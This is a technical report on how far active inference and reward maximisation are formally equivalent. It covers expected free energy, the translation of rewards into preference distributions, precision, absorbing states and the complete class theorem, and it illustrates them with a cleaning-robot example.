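# Active inference and reward maximisation: how far the two are formally equivalent

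## The two descriptions of a goal-directed agent

Reinforcement learning and active inference are mathematical theories of how an agent (an animal, a robot, a computer program) chooses what to do. A reinforcement learning agent receives a number, the reward, for each situation it ends up in, and acts to maximise the total reward it expects. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its world and a probability distribution over observations that gives higher probability to the ones it prefers. It acts to make its observations match that distribution and to learn about the parts of the world it cannot observe directly.

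The reward tradition is the older of the two. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Active inference came out of neuroscience, in particular the free energy principle, whose best-known advocate is Karl Friston. It starts from the premise that an organism stays alive only while its sensations stay within a hospitable range. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives body temperature as an example. People are born with a preference for about 37 °C, which the theory treats as an expectation that experience cannot revise.

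Active inference and reward maximisation can describe much of the same behaviour, and some proponents of active inference hold that it needs no reward function. How far the two are equivalent depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what "equivalent" means. The question also matters for how to give an artificial agent a goal. If a reward only roughly captures the designer's intention, an agent that maximises it can produce bad results. Specifying the goal as preferred observations might or might not work better.

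### Maximising reward

A robot works in a single room that is either clean or dirty, and at each step it either scrubs or waits. Scrubbing turns a dirty room clean with probability 0.9, and waiting leaves a dirty room dirty. A clean room stays clean whichever the robot does. If the robot always knows the state of the room, its problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s) that gives each state a number. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In this example, the reward is 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one. A reward that also depends on the action, such as a penalty for battery use, can be written in this form by including the last action in the state.

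A policy π(a | s, t) gives the probability of each action in each state at each time. Its expected return from state s is the average total reward still to come:

V(s, t) = E[R(sₜ₊₁) + R(sₜ₊₂) + … + R(s_T)]

Here T is the last step. If there is no last step, the sum may diverge, so reinforcement learning usually multiplies each reward by a discount factor below 1 for each step of delay. If the room is dirty and two steps are left, a robot that scrubs twice has a clean room with probability 0.9 after the first step and 0.99 after the second, so its expected return is 1.89. If it waits and then scrubs, its expected return is only 0.9.

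A policy is Bellman optimal when no other policy has a higher expected return from any state at any time. Da Costa and colleagues prove that every finite MDP has at least one such policy, and it may have several: the robot loses nothing by waiting in a clean room, and nothing by scrubbing there either. One finds such a policy by working backwards. The last decision is easy, since only one reward depends on it. Once the best last action for each state is known, the decision before it becomes just as easy, and so on to the start. The Bellman equation puts this into a line:

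V(s, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + V(s′, t+1)]

The sum runs over next states s′, and V is zero at the last step.

Suppose the robot now sees the room only through a camera, which gives a clean-looking picture with probability 0.8 when the room is clean and 0.2 when it is dirty. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP together with a set of observations and the probability P(o | s) of each observation o in each state s. In general, the best action depends on the whole history of pictures and actions, which grows without limit.

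The way round this is to replace the history by a belief, b(s), which is simply a probability distribution over the hidden states. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques from operations research to bear on problems of this kind. As Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, sets out, the belief holds everything in the history that matters for the choice. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule updates it:

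b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over old states s updates the old belief for the effect of the action. The factor in front weights each new state by how probable the picture is in that state. Suppose the robot starts at even odds that the room is clean, then scrubs. Before it looks, its probability for a clean room is 0.95. A clean-looking picture, which has probability 0.77, raises that to 0.99. A dirty-looking picture lowers it only to 0.83, because after a scrub a misleading picture is more likely than a dirty room.

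A POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP, called the belief MDP, if we treat each belief b as a state with reward Σ b(s)R(s). The only remaining randomness is in which belief comes next. The best policy in the belief MDP is the Bayes optimal policy of the POMDP, and it already gathers information wherever doing so leads to more reward later.

### Fitting a model to observations

Active inference keeps the states, actions and probabilities of the POMDP and drops the reward. What remains is the generative model:

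P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s)

The generative model gives the probability of each hidden state together with each observation that the state might produce. P(s) is the prior, which for the robot is its prediction before the picture arrives. Perception means inferring the posterior, P(s | o), from the observation. Computing the posterior exactly requires P(o), a sum over every possible hidden state, which takes too much computation in a large model. The agent therefore adjusts a simpler distribution, Q(s), to match the posterior as closely as it can.

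"Close" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x) / P(x))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from Q to P measures how poorly P substitutes for Q. It is the average, over draws from Q, of the log of Q's probability divided by P's, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It also depends on their order. If Q is a fifty-fifty distribution and P is ninety-ten, the divergence is 0.51 nats, but swapping them gives 0.37.

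The posterior is just what the agent does not have, so it cannot compute this divergence. It can compute the variational free energy:

F = Σ Q(s) [log Q(s) − log P(o, s)] = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − log P(o)

Variational free energy, F, measures how badly a belief Q accounts for the agent's observation under a given model. The last term, −log P(o), is the observation's surprise, a technical term for how improbable it is under the model. The divergence cannot be negative, so F is an upper bound on surprise. Changing Q does not affect the surprise, so any change in Q that lowers F brings Q closer to the posterior. Suppose the robot waits at even odds and gets a clean-looking picture. The surprise is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the robot keeps its old belief, F is 0.92. If it moves to the correct posterior, 0.8 for clean, F falls to 0.69, its minimum.

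### Expected free energy

For planning, the agent needs a score for observations it has not yet had. Let Q(s | a) be the distribution of future states that the agent predicts under a sequence of actions a, and Q(o | a) the distribution of observations that follows from it. Let C(o) be the preference distribution, in which more probable means more wanted. (The usual way to obtain C from a reward makes log C(o) a multiple of the reward, plus a constant.) Expected free energy, in the form that Wei describes as the most common, is

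G(a) = − E[log C(o)] − E[KL[Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a)]]

with both averages over Q(o | a), and the agent looks for the actions that make G smallest. The first average is the pragmatic value, which is high when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second is the epistemic value: how far, on average, the coming observation will move the agent's belief about the hidden states. Both carry a minus sign, so a low G means a lot of each.

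The literature often writes P(o) both for the agent's preferences and for the probability of an observation under the generative model. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) traces several hidden inconsistencies to this double use. It separates a forecast distribution, which is what the agent predicts, from a target distribution, which is what the agent wants. In this report, Q is the forecast distribution and C is the target distribution.

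The other usual form of G comes from a single use of Bayes' rule. Within the agent's own forecast,

Q(s | o, a) / Q(s | a) = P(o | s) / Q(o | a)

The epistemic value is the average logarithm of the left side, so it is also the average logarithm of the right side, E[log P(o | s)] − E[log Q(o | a)]. Put this into G and collect the two terms that concern observations alone:

G(a) = KL[Q(o | a) ‖ C(o)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

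The first term is the risk, the divergence of predicted from preferred observations. The second is the ambiguity. H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution, so ambiguity measures how unpredictable the observations would remain if the agent knew the state. The robot at even odds, with C giving 0.9 to a clean-looking picture and 0.1 to a dirty-looking one, has these scores for its next step, in nats:

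| Action | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub | −0.61 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Wait | −1.20 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

Both forms give the same G, and the robot scrubs. It would learn more by waiting, because after a scrub it is already fairly sure of the answer.

The derivation assumes that Q(s | o, a) is the exact posterior that follows from the agent's forecast and its camera model. If the agent only approximates that posterior, the ratio above no longer holds and the two forms differ. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, and the review *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) state this assumption explicitly.

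A further condition applies when the preferences concern states, as they do in much of this literature. Risk is then KL[Q(s | a) ‖ C(s)], and Champion and colleagues show that, if forecast and target share the same observation probabilities P(o | s), this version of G is an upper bound on the one above. The gap is the average divergence between two posteriors, one starting from the predicted states and the other from the preferred states. Da Costa and colleagues, in their synthesis of the discrete theory, take the gap to be near zero, but good inference alone does not ensure this, because the two posteriors start from different priors. If the robot's lens is covered, so that either picture comes up half the time whatever the room is like, the gap remains even when the robot reasons perfectly. With preferences over pictures, scrubbing and waiting score the same, while with a preference for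 a clean room, scrubbing still scores better. Champion and colleagues write that minimising the upper bound will also minimise the quantity below it, but the two need not have the same minima. In this case, waiting ties for the minimum of the lower quantity but does not minimise the upper bound.

They also found that not every preference over observations corresponds to a preference over states. The robot's C is an example. Even a room that is certainly clean gives a clean-looking picture only 80 per cent of the time, so no distribution over rooms yields the 90 per cent that C specifies. Solving for one gives values of about 1.17 for a clean room and −0.17 for a dirty room, which are not valid probabilities.

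Expected free energy (G) is different from variational free energy (F) extended to future observations. Millidge and colleagues constructed what they regard as the natural extension of F and found that it discourages exploration, so the epistemic term in G must have another source. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) gives one way to connect the two. It starts from a variational free energy whose generative model contains a preference prior and additional "epistemic priors", and obtains the average of G plus a complexity term and a constant. However, the information seeking enters through priors chosen for that purpose.

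### Policies and action sequences

The word "policy" has different meanings in the two fields. In reinforcement learning, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman describe policies as mappings from environmental states to actions, and in a POMDP they map beliefs to actions. In much active inference work, including the glossary of Da Costa and colleagues, a policy is a fixed list of actions, one for each coming step. Below, "policy" always means the mapping, and a fixed list is called an "action sequence".

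With two decisions to make, the robot has four fixed action sequences, but eight plans in which the second action can depend on the picture it sees after the first. One of the eight is "wait, then scrub if the room looks dirty", which no fixed sequence can express. An active inference agent can plan again after each picture, so its behaviour does respond to what it sees. But when it scores a sequence in advance, it treats the later actions as if they could not depend on what it will see.

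Wei makes the difference exact by writing the minimisation of G as its own belief MDP. The reward in this MDP is pragmatic plus epistemic value, and beliefs are predicted forward without being updated on the observations along the way. The Bayes optimal agent has a different reward and different dynamics. Sophisticated inference, a recursive form of active inference, removes much of the difference in dynamics by planning over what the agent will believe and do after each future observation.

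### What "equivalent" can mean

Claims that active inference and reward maximisation are equivalent vary in strength. The strongest is that they have the same objective up to a constant, meaning that one objective equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant that is the same for every plan. The two objectives then rank all plans in the same order, including the bad ones. The two forms of G are equivalent in this sense under exact inference. So are pragmatic value and expected reward, if log C is a multiple of the reward plus a constant. G as a whole and expected reward generally are not, because the epistemic value differs from plan to plan.

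A weaker claim is that the two agents choose the same actions under stated conditions. Their objectives may differ, as long as the same plan is best under both. In their paper on reward, Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit where C puts all its probability on the states with the highest reward, an action sequence that minimises G also maximises expected reward. A sequence that maximises expected reward may not minimise G, because sequences that tie on reward can differ in G.

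Such results hold only under their conditions, as the robot example shows. An agent that maximises a reward based on the next picture will scrub if a clean-looking picture earns more, however small the difference in reward. The active inference robot also scrubs when C assigns a clean-looking picture a probability of 0.9. If that probability is below about 0.64, the robot waits, because the extra information from waiting, 0.15 nats, outweighs the extra pragmatic value of scrubbing.

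The weakest claim is that the two theories can describe the same behaviours. Any behaviour that follows from some reward function also follows from some choice of preferences and generative model, and vice versa. Da Costa and colleagues come close to this claim in their synthesis, where they write that any scheme that optimises an objective can be recast as minimising surprise, if the optimal values are taken to be the agent's preferences. This is true but not very informative, because the preferences can be chosen after the behaviour is known. It does not imply that an agent with a given reward and an agent with the corresponding preferences will act alike, and it does not help a designer who has yet to choose the preferences.

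## Turning a reward function into a preference distribution and back

A designer who has a reward function and wants to build an active inference agent must replace the rewards with a preference distribution. The usual translation, the log-reward map, gives each observation a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

C(o) = exp(βR(o)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(βR(o))

The sum runs over all possible observations, so dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The precision β is a positive number that converts units of reward into nats. Taking the logarithm gives

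log C(o) = βR(o) − log Z

and rearranging gives the map in the other direction, R(o) = (log C(o) + log Z) / β. Somebody who starts from C does not know Z. Any number will do in place of log Z, since it only decides which level of reward counts as zero.

Averaging log C(o) over the observations that the agent predicts under a plan gives the pragmatic value:

E[log C(o)] = βE[R(o)] − log Z

Z depends on the rewards and on β but is the same for every plan, so pragmatic value and expected reward rank all plans in the same order. This result holds even when the agent's forecasts are wrong, because the proof uses only the rule that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The result covers only the pragmatic part of expected free energy.

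### What the map preserves

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

| Reward | exp(R) | C when β = 1 | log C when β = 1 | C when β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.408 | 0.867 |
| 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.408 | 0.117 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.408 | 0.016 |

When β is 1, the log preferences are one nat apart, just as the rewards are one unit apart. Adding 10 to all three rewards multiplies each exponential and Z by the same factor, so C doesn't change. Doubling the rewards changes C unless β is halved. C therefore preserves only the differences between rewards, multiplied by β.

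Reward differences are enough to compare gambles. An even chance of the best and the worst outcome has an expected reward of 1, the same as getting the middle outcome for certain. The pragmatic value is −1.408 in both cases. Averaging the probabilities would wrongly favour the gamble, because the mean of 0.665 and 0.090 is 0.378, which is above the middle outcome's 0.245.

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with a probability distribution and asking which rewards could express it. They required rewards to be real numbers, to be higher for more probable events, and to add up, so that the reward for having a coffee and a croissant is the reward for the coffee plus the reward for the croissant given the coffee. Probabilities multiply where these rewards add, and Ortega and Braun prove that only k log P, with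 k positive, meets all the requirements. Treating more probable events as more desirable is reasonable for a distribution like C, which exists to express preferences, but in a forecast it would make likely bad weather desirable. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) contains a similar theorem, which gives a one-to-one conversion between differences in utility and probabilities.

This makes it hard to claim that active inference does without rewards. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. They also point out that scaled-up active inference agents often receive the environment's reward as one of their observations and prefer high values of it. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, translate in the other direction.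 They treat expected free energy as a negative value function (minus the return still to come) and learn the preferences from expert behaviour. The same problem in reinforcement learning, inferring a reward function from what an expert does, is called inverse reinforcement learning.

In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) tested the translation on FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a nine-square grid to fetch a frisbee. One of two squares holds the frisbee and the other is a hole, and reaching either ends the episode. They converted several reward schemes into preferences and ran 100 agents of each kind for 100 episodes. When the reward was 100 for the frisbee and −100 for the hole, the active inference agents averaged 99.5 out of 100. Agents using Bayesian reinforcement learning, which also track their uncertainty, averaged 99.8.

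When the only non-zero reward was the −100 for the hole, both kinds of agent scored zero. Either square might have been the hole, so they avoided both until time ran out. The preferences, like the reward function, ranked all other outcomes equally. The results fit the algebra, but in a nine-square lake there is little chance for information gain to make the two kinds of agent behave differently, and Sajid and colleagues caution that the lake does not represent discrete environments in general.

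### Longer plans and rewards for actions

Rewards over a sequence add up, so the corresponding preferences multiply. Da Costa and colleagues, in their paper on reward maximisation, extend the map to a whole trajectory of T steps:

C(s₁, …, s_T) = exp(β[R(s₁) + … + R(s_T)]) / Zᵀ = C(s₁) × … × C(s_T)

With the three rewards above, getting 2 and then 0 has the same total as getting 1 twice, so both sequences have a preference of about 0.060. The normalising sum includes every sequence of T states, even those the agent cannot bring about. This is harmless because the sum contributes only the constant T log Z.

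Discounting requires a separate preference distribution for each step. With a discount factor γ, the distribution for t steps ahead is proportional to exp(βγᵗR). With γ = 0.9, the preferences for ten steps ahead are about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. Their order is the same as without discounting, but they are closer together. Active inference already allows preferences to vary with time. Torresan and colleagues use this for what they call goal shaping, in which the agent has a different goal at each step and the goals together trace a route. They compare it to reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide a learner.

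If rewards depend on the action, and the state therefore includes the last action, the preference distribution covers each combination of action and room. Suppose the cleaning robot gets 1 for a clean room and loses 0.2 of battery whenever it scrubs. With β = 1, its preferences are:

| Last action | Clean room | Dirty room |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Scrub | 0.33 | 0.12 |

In each column the two log preferences differ by 0.2, the penalty for using the battery. The robot has no uncertainty about the action it has just taken, so adding the action to the state does not change the epistemic value.

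A reward on observations also implies a reward for acting in a given state, which Wei computes by averaging over the next state and then over what the agent would observe there. If the robot gets 1 for a clean-looking picture, scrubbing a dirty room has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and waiting in one has an expected reward of 0.2. Pragmatic value is then an ordinary expected reward on the belief MDP, so the known results about such rewards apply to it.

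### Episodes that can end early

The constant log Z cancels in a comparison of two plans only if they have the same number of steps, because each step adds −log Z to the total. In reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward also affects comparisons between plans of different lengths, but the designer can choose that constant. In active inference, normalising the preference distribution fixes it. A probability is never above 1, so the log preference of a discrete outcome is never above 0, and an extra step can never raise the total.

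Suppose the earlier agent, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, can either collect the best outcome three times or quit after the first. Its return is 6 if it stays and 2 if it quits, so it should stay. The summed log preferences are −1.22 for staying and −0.41 for quitting, so an agent that maximises this sum quits.

This problem has arisen in practice in imitation learning. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied programs that learn from an expert using a classifier, which estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert. The programs receive a reward calculated from D. One common choice is log D, which is never positive. Because the programs implicitly assigned zero reward to everything after the end of an episode, they had an incentive to finish early, whatever the expert had done. Another choice, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and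 can make a program circle near the expert's path, collecting reward without finishing the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies "termination bias" and "survival bias". These programs do not minimise expected free energy, but log D is the logarithm of a probability, as log C is, so the same arithmetic applies.

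The remedy is to make every plan the same length. An episode that ends early passes into an absorbing state, one that the agent cannot leave, and stays there until step T. The absorbing state has its own reward and hence its own preference. A pair of test problems in *DERAIL* (2020) shows why it needs one. The agent can move back and forth between two states or go to a third, which ends the episode. In one version all rewards are +1, so it should keep going. In the other they are all −1, so it should stop. If C covers only the two ordinary states, both versions give it the same values, a half each, and the difference between the tasks has vanished. Adding the final state with a reward of 0, and setting β to 1, brings it back:

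| Version | Each ordinary state | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards +1 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| All rewards −1 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

Kostrikov and colleagues used the same technique. They marked absorbing states with an extra indicator and let the program learn a reward for them from the expert's behaviour.

The designer still has to decide what reward to assign to the absorbing state. In the FrozenLake model of Sajid and colleagues, the frisbee's square is absorbing, and an agent there keeps observing a positive score. If planning counts all the remaining steps, an agent that arrives early satisfies the preference at more steps than one that arrives late. A reward given only once favours early arrival only if there is a discount or a penalty for each move. To translate a one-time reward exactly, the designer has to add a state with zero reward after the frisbee's square.

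### Infinite, forbidden and continuous outcomes

Da Costa and colleagues assume finitely many states and finite rewards, which guarantees that Z is finite and every state has positive probability. Without these assumptions, the map between reward functions and preference distributions can fail.

If there are infinitely many outcomes, the sum of exp(βR) may be infinite, and then no preference distribution corresponds to the reward. For example, an agent that is indifferent between all whole numbers has no preference distribution, because no probability distribution gives every whole number the same probability. Whether the sum converges can also depend on β. If outcome n = 1, 2, 3, … has reward −2 log n, the sum converges when β is above one half and diverges otherwise. Ortega and Braun state their conversion theorem for any countable set of outcomes whose desirabilities have an upper limit.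 The indifferent agent meets that condition but has no preference distribution, so on an infinite set the theorem also needs the sum to converge.

A forbidden outcome causes the opposite difficulty. The designer can set C = 0 for it, but log 0 is minus infinity, so no finite reward corresponds to it. Any plan with any chance of producing the outcome then has infinite expected free energy, and if every plan carries some chance of it, the agent cannot compare them. The cleaning robot can get a dirty-looking picture whatever it does, so if C were 0 for such pictures, scrubbing and waiting would both have infinite expected free energy.

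Giving an outcome a very small preferred probability instead of zero avoids an infinite penalty, but the size of that probability matters. Relative to an outcome with probability close to 1, a probability of one in a thousand gives a penalty of 6.9 nats. A probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which a programmer might use just to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, gives a penalty of 36.8 nats. Both may look like "practically never", but the second makes the agent give up more than five times as much to avoid the same risk.

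Continuous observations raise a subtler problem. C is then a density, which gives probability per unit of the measurement, and a density depends on the scale. Suppose that y = f(x) is a new scale for the same observation, with f smooth and one-to-one. A small interval must have the same probability on either scale, so

c_Y(y) = c_X(x) / |f′(x)|

log c_Y(y) = log c_X(x) − log |f′(x)|, whereas R_Y(y) = R_X(x)

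When a function f converts observations to a new scale, the reward for each observation stays the same, but the log density gains an extra term. If f is linear, as in the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the term is a constant and cancels between plans of equal length. It doesn't cancel between plans of different lengths, and going from metres to millimetres, for example, lowers the log density by 6.9 nats at every step. If f is not linear, the term varies from one observation to another and can change the agent's choice.

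Suppose the robot measures dust as a positive number x, with reward −x and β = 1. Its preference density is e⁻ˣ, so less dust is always better. An engineer then changes the sensor to a logarithmic scale, y = log x, and converts the density correctly. The new log density is log x − x, which is highest at x = 1. On the original scale, a plan that reliably brings the dust down to 0.1 scores −0.1 and beats a plan that leaves it at 1, which scores −1. On the new scale, the first plan scores −2.4 and loses to the second, which still scores −1. The epistemic value is the same on both scales, so no term in expected free energy offsets the change.

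Defining C relative to a reference density m keeps the score of an observation from depending on the scale used to measure it. If C is proportional to m exp(βR) and the score is log(C/m), a change of scale f multiplies both C and m by 1/|f′|, which cancels in the ratio. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) gives the general form with a reference distribution p₀ and notes that the plain exponential form implicitly takes p₀ to be uniform. If p₀ is a proper probability distribution and the reward has an upper limit, the normaliser is finite even with infinitely many outcomes. The designer must still divide C by p₀ before taking the log, because log C alone would mix an outcome's reward with its probability under p₀.

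A finite set of outcomes has a reference measure too, because counting each outcome once is a choice. Suppose the robot's preference is 0.9 for a clean-looking picture and 0.1 for a dirty-looking one. If a better camera distinguishes two kinds of clean picture and the designer splits the 0.9 equally between them, each gets 0.45, and the gap in log preference between each kind and the dirty picture falls from 2.2 nats to 1.5. A designer who starts from rewards avoids this problem by giving both kinds of clean picture the old reward.

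### What β does

With the map in place, expected free energy is

G(a) = −βE[R(o)] − epistemic value + log Z

Epistemic value is measured in nats and reward in whatever units the designer used. β converts between them, so one nat of expected information is worth 1/β units of reward. Suppose the cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for a clean-looking picture and 0 for a dirty-looking one. The robot switches from waiting to scrubbing at a preference of about 0.64, which corresponds to a β of about 0.57. The preference of 0.9 corresponds to a β of 2.2, which makes a nat worth 0.46 units of reward.

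When expected reward is the whole objective, β has no effect on which plan is best, and Ortega and Braun are right that their constant k only sets the units. The units matter once the objective also includes information gain. If a designer records rewards in cents instead of euros and leaves β unchanged, a reward maximiser behaves as before, but an active inference agent will pay only a hundredth as much for information. Wei's formulation adds reward and information gain with no separate weight, so the scale of the reward function sets their relative importance in place of β.

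Sajid and colleagues contrast active inference with reinforcement learning methods that need a temperature parameter to weigh reward from the environment against the agent's own motivation to explore. They write that active inference has no such parameter, though they acknowledge that the precision of its priors plays a similar role. Under the log-reward map, the sharpness of C sets this balance, and how much weight information should have is disputed. Their FrozenLake experiments used more than one setting. Falling into the hole counted for −4 nats in the main comparison, while in the test of reward schemes a reward of −100 became −log 5, or about −1.6 nats.

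A larger β also concentrates preferences on the best outcomes, and in the limit C assigns probability only to those with the highest reward. Torresan and colleagues compared "hard" preferences, with nearly all the probability on one square of a nine-square maze, with "soft" ones spread according to distance from the goal. When the agents also had intermediate goals, hard preferences worked better, with all ten agents reaching the final goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Without intermediate goals, soft preferences did very slightly better. An experiment with ten agents in one small maze cannot establish a general rule, but it gives no reason to think that sharper preferences are always better.

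The literature also uses "precision" for a factor that multiplies all of G when the agent converts its scores into action probabilities. This factor controls how random the agent's choices are, but it does not change the exchange rate between reward and information, because it scales both equally.

The reward function does not determine β, but a required average reward can. In Gottwald and Braun's account, β is a multiplier that one adjusts until the distribution has the required average. For the three outcomes worth 2, 1 and 0, the average reward under C is 1.58 when β is 1 and 1.85 when β is 2. A designer can therefore fix β by choosing the average reward under C, provided it lies between 1, the average when all three outcomes are equally preferred, and 2, the maximum.

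## The complete class theorem and the claim that priors can replace cost functions

The log-reward map rewrites a reward as a preference distribution, but somebody still has to supply the reward. Several papers on active inference go further and claim that an agent needs no reward or cost function, because its prior beliefs can replace it. (A cost, or loss, is a reward with the sign reversed.) Some of them appeal to the complete class theorem, a result about statistical decisions that goes back to a 1947 paper by Abraham Wald.

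### A car that expects to reach the top

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, write that "we do not need to invoke the notion of reward, value or utility". Their demonstration uses the mountain car problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning. A car has to park at the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope and use the momentum of the descent.

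Before any training, they chose a desired density, a bell curve over position and speed centred on the parking place. They then added forces to the landscape, varying with the car's position and speed, and optimised these forces until the long-run distribution of the car's states came close to the desired density. During training, the agent could not act. In each of 16 trials a random push moved the car, the added forces brought it to the parking place, and the agent learned to predict this motion.

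For the test, they removed the added forces and let the agent act to cancel its prediction errors. The agent expected the car to back away and then swing up to the top, and it drove the car there by acting to fulfil that expectation, even against a simulated wind. When they lowered the agent's confidence in its expectations, the car rocked back and forth for longer than necessary. When they lowered it further, the car never left the bottom.

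This agent never receives a reward, but its designers specified the goal by choosing the desired density. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the controlled landscape involves an "implicit cost-function". They also say that they can optimise the car's path without reference to policy optimisation. That is harder to accept, because the added forces assign a push to every position and speed, under the same engine limit as the agent's own actions. They amount to a policy, and the optimiser had solved the control problem by finding them before the agent learned anything.

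The agent does without a value function, the expected total reward from each state, which many reinforcement learning methods have to estimate. This can save a lot of computation, but it does not remove the cost function. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, another active inference agent solves the mountain car problem without a value function, but it is given a cost function.

### Building the optimal policy into a belief

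Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, give a more general recipe. Take an MDP and its optimal policy π. Then give the agent a fixed belief that states follow one another as they would if somebody were carrying out π:

P(s′ | s) = P(s′ | s, π(s))

The agent chooses the action whose next observation is, on average, most probable under this belief. They conclude that the agent acts exactly as the optimal policy does.

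The conclusion holds if each action has a predictable result, but it can fail if results are random. Suppose an agent can take a free lottery ticket that wins 10 with probability 0.4, or leave it and win nothing. The optimal policy takes the ticket, so the agent believes that it will win with probability 0.4. Winning nothing is therefore the more probable observation, and leaving the ticket makes it more probable still. If the agent sees the outcome through a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time, the expected log probability is −1.03 for leaving the ticket and −1.17 for taking it, so the agent leaves it.

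Even where the recipe works, the belief contains π, and somebody had to work out π from the reward. Another construction in the same paper avoids this by having the agent do its own planning. The agent has a prior over its final state and infers which actions would take it there. Friston and colleagues illustrate this with a mountain car that has 1,024 discrete states and a prior that it will end at the parking place with zero speed. The prior over final states replaces a terminal cost, and the designer chooses it for the same purpose.

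They also argue that priors can express behaviour that no value function can. A value function gives each state a number, and an agent that always moves towards higher numbers cannot go in circles, but walking and writing involve cyclic movement. This argument applies to agents that follow the slope of a value function, but not to reward maximisation in general. For example, if a robot gets a reward of 1 for every clockwise step around a courtyard, the optimal policy is to circle for as long as the reward lasts. Every corner has the same value, so there is no slope to follow, but the reward still favours one direction.

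### What the complete class theorem says

The theorem concerns a decision that depends on an unknown state of the world. Suppose an inspection robot looks at a room through the earlier camera, which gives the right picture with probability 0.8. The robot then either calls a cleaner or passes the room. Passing a dirty room costs 3, calling a cleaner to a clean room costs 1, and a correct decision costs nothing. A decision rule δ gives an action for each picture, and its risk in state s is its average loss when s is the true state:

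Risk(s, δ) = Σ P(o | s) L(s, δ(o))

The sum runs over the possible pictures. With one picture and two actions, there are four rules that do not involve chance:

| Rule | Risk if dirty | Risk if clean | Prior probability of dirt for which the rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call | 0 | 1 | Above 0.57 |
| Follow the picture | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.57 |
| Always pass | 3 | 0 | Below 0.08 |
| Do the opposite of the picture | 2.4 | 0.8 | None |

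One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and is lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Following the picture dominates doing the opposite, and the other three rules are admissible. The last column gives the priors for which each rule has the lowest average risk, Σ P(s) Risk(s, δ). Statisticians call such a rule a Bayes rule for that prior. This is different from Bayes' rule for updating beliefs.

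If there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent may choose at random between rules, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. Infinite problems need extra conditions, for instance that the set of achievable risks is closed and bounded below. In these problems, some admissible rules may be only limits of Bayes rules. *Statistical decision theory* notes that the prior may then be improper, meaning its weights do not add up to a finite total.

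For two states, the theorem can be proved geometrically. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the two states. Choosing at random between two rules gives the points on the line between them, so the points fill a shape without dents. An admissible rule lies on the lower left edge, since otherwise another rule would have a lower risk in one state and no higher risk in the other. Through any point on that edge, a straight line can be drawn with the whole shape on or above it. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states, and these weights, scaled to add up to one, are the prior. The rule of following the picture is at a corner of the shape, so many such lines pass through it and it is best under a range of priors.

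### How priors and losses trade off

After seeing a picture o, the robot's expected loss from action a is

Σ P(s | o) L(s, a) = (1 / P(o)) Σ P(o | s) P(s) L(s, a)

P(o) is the same for every action, so the prior and the loss affect the choice only through their product, P(s)L(s, a). If we multiply the prior by any positive weight w(s), rescale it to add up to one, and divide the loss by w(s), the agent will make the same choices.

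Suppose a cautious robot thinks a room is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and assigns a cost of 3 to missing a dirty room and 1 to a false alarm. A pessimistic robot gives dirt a probability of 0.75 and assigns both errors a cost of 1. Multiplying the cost of each error by the prior probability of the room state in which it can occur gives 1.5 for a missed dirty room and 0.5 for a false alarm for the cautious robot, and 0.75 and 0.25 for the pessimistic one. The ratio is 3 to 1 in both cases, so both robots call the cleaner whenever the evidence is more than a third as probable in a dirty room as in a clean one. This is true for any camera and any number of pictures, as long as the robots' priors don't change.

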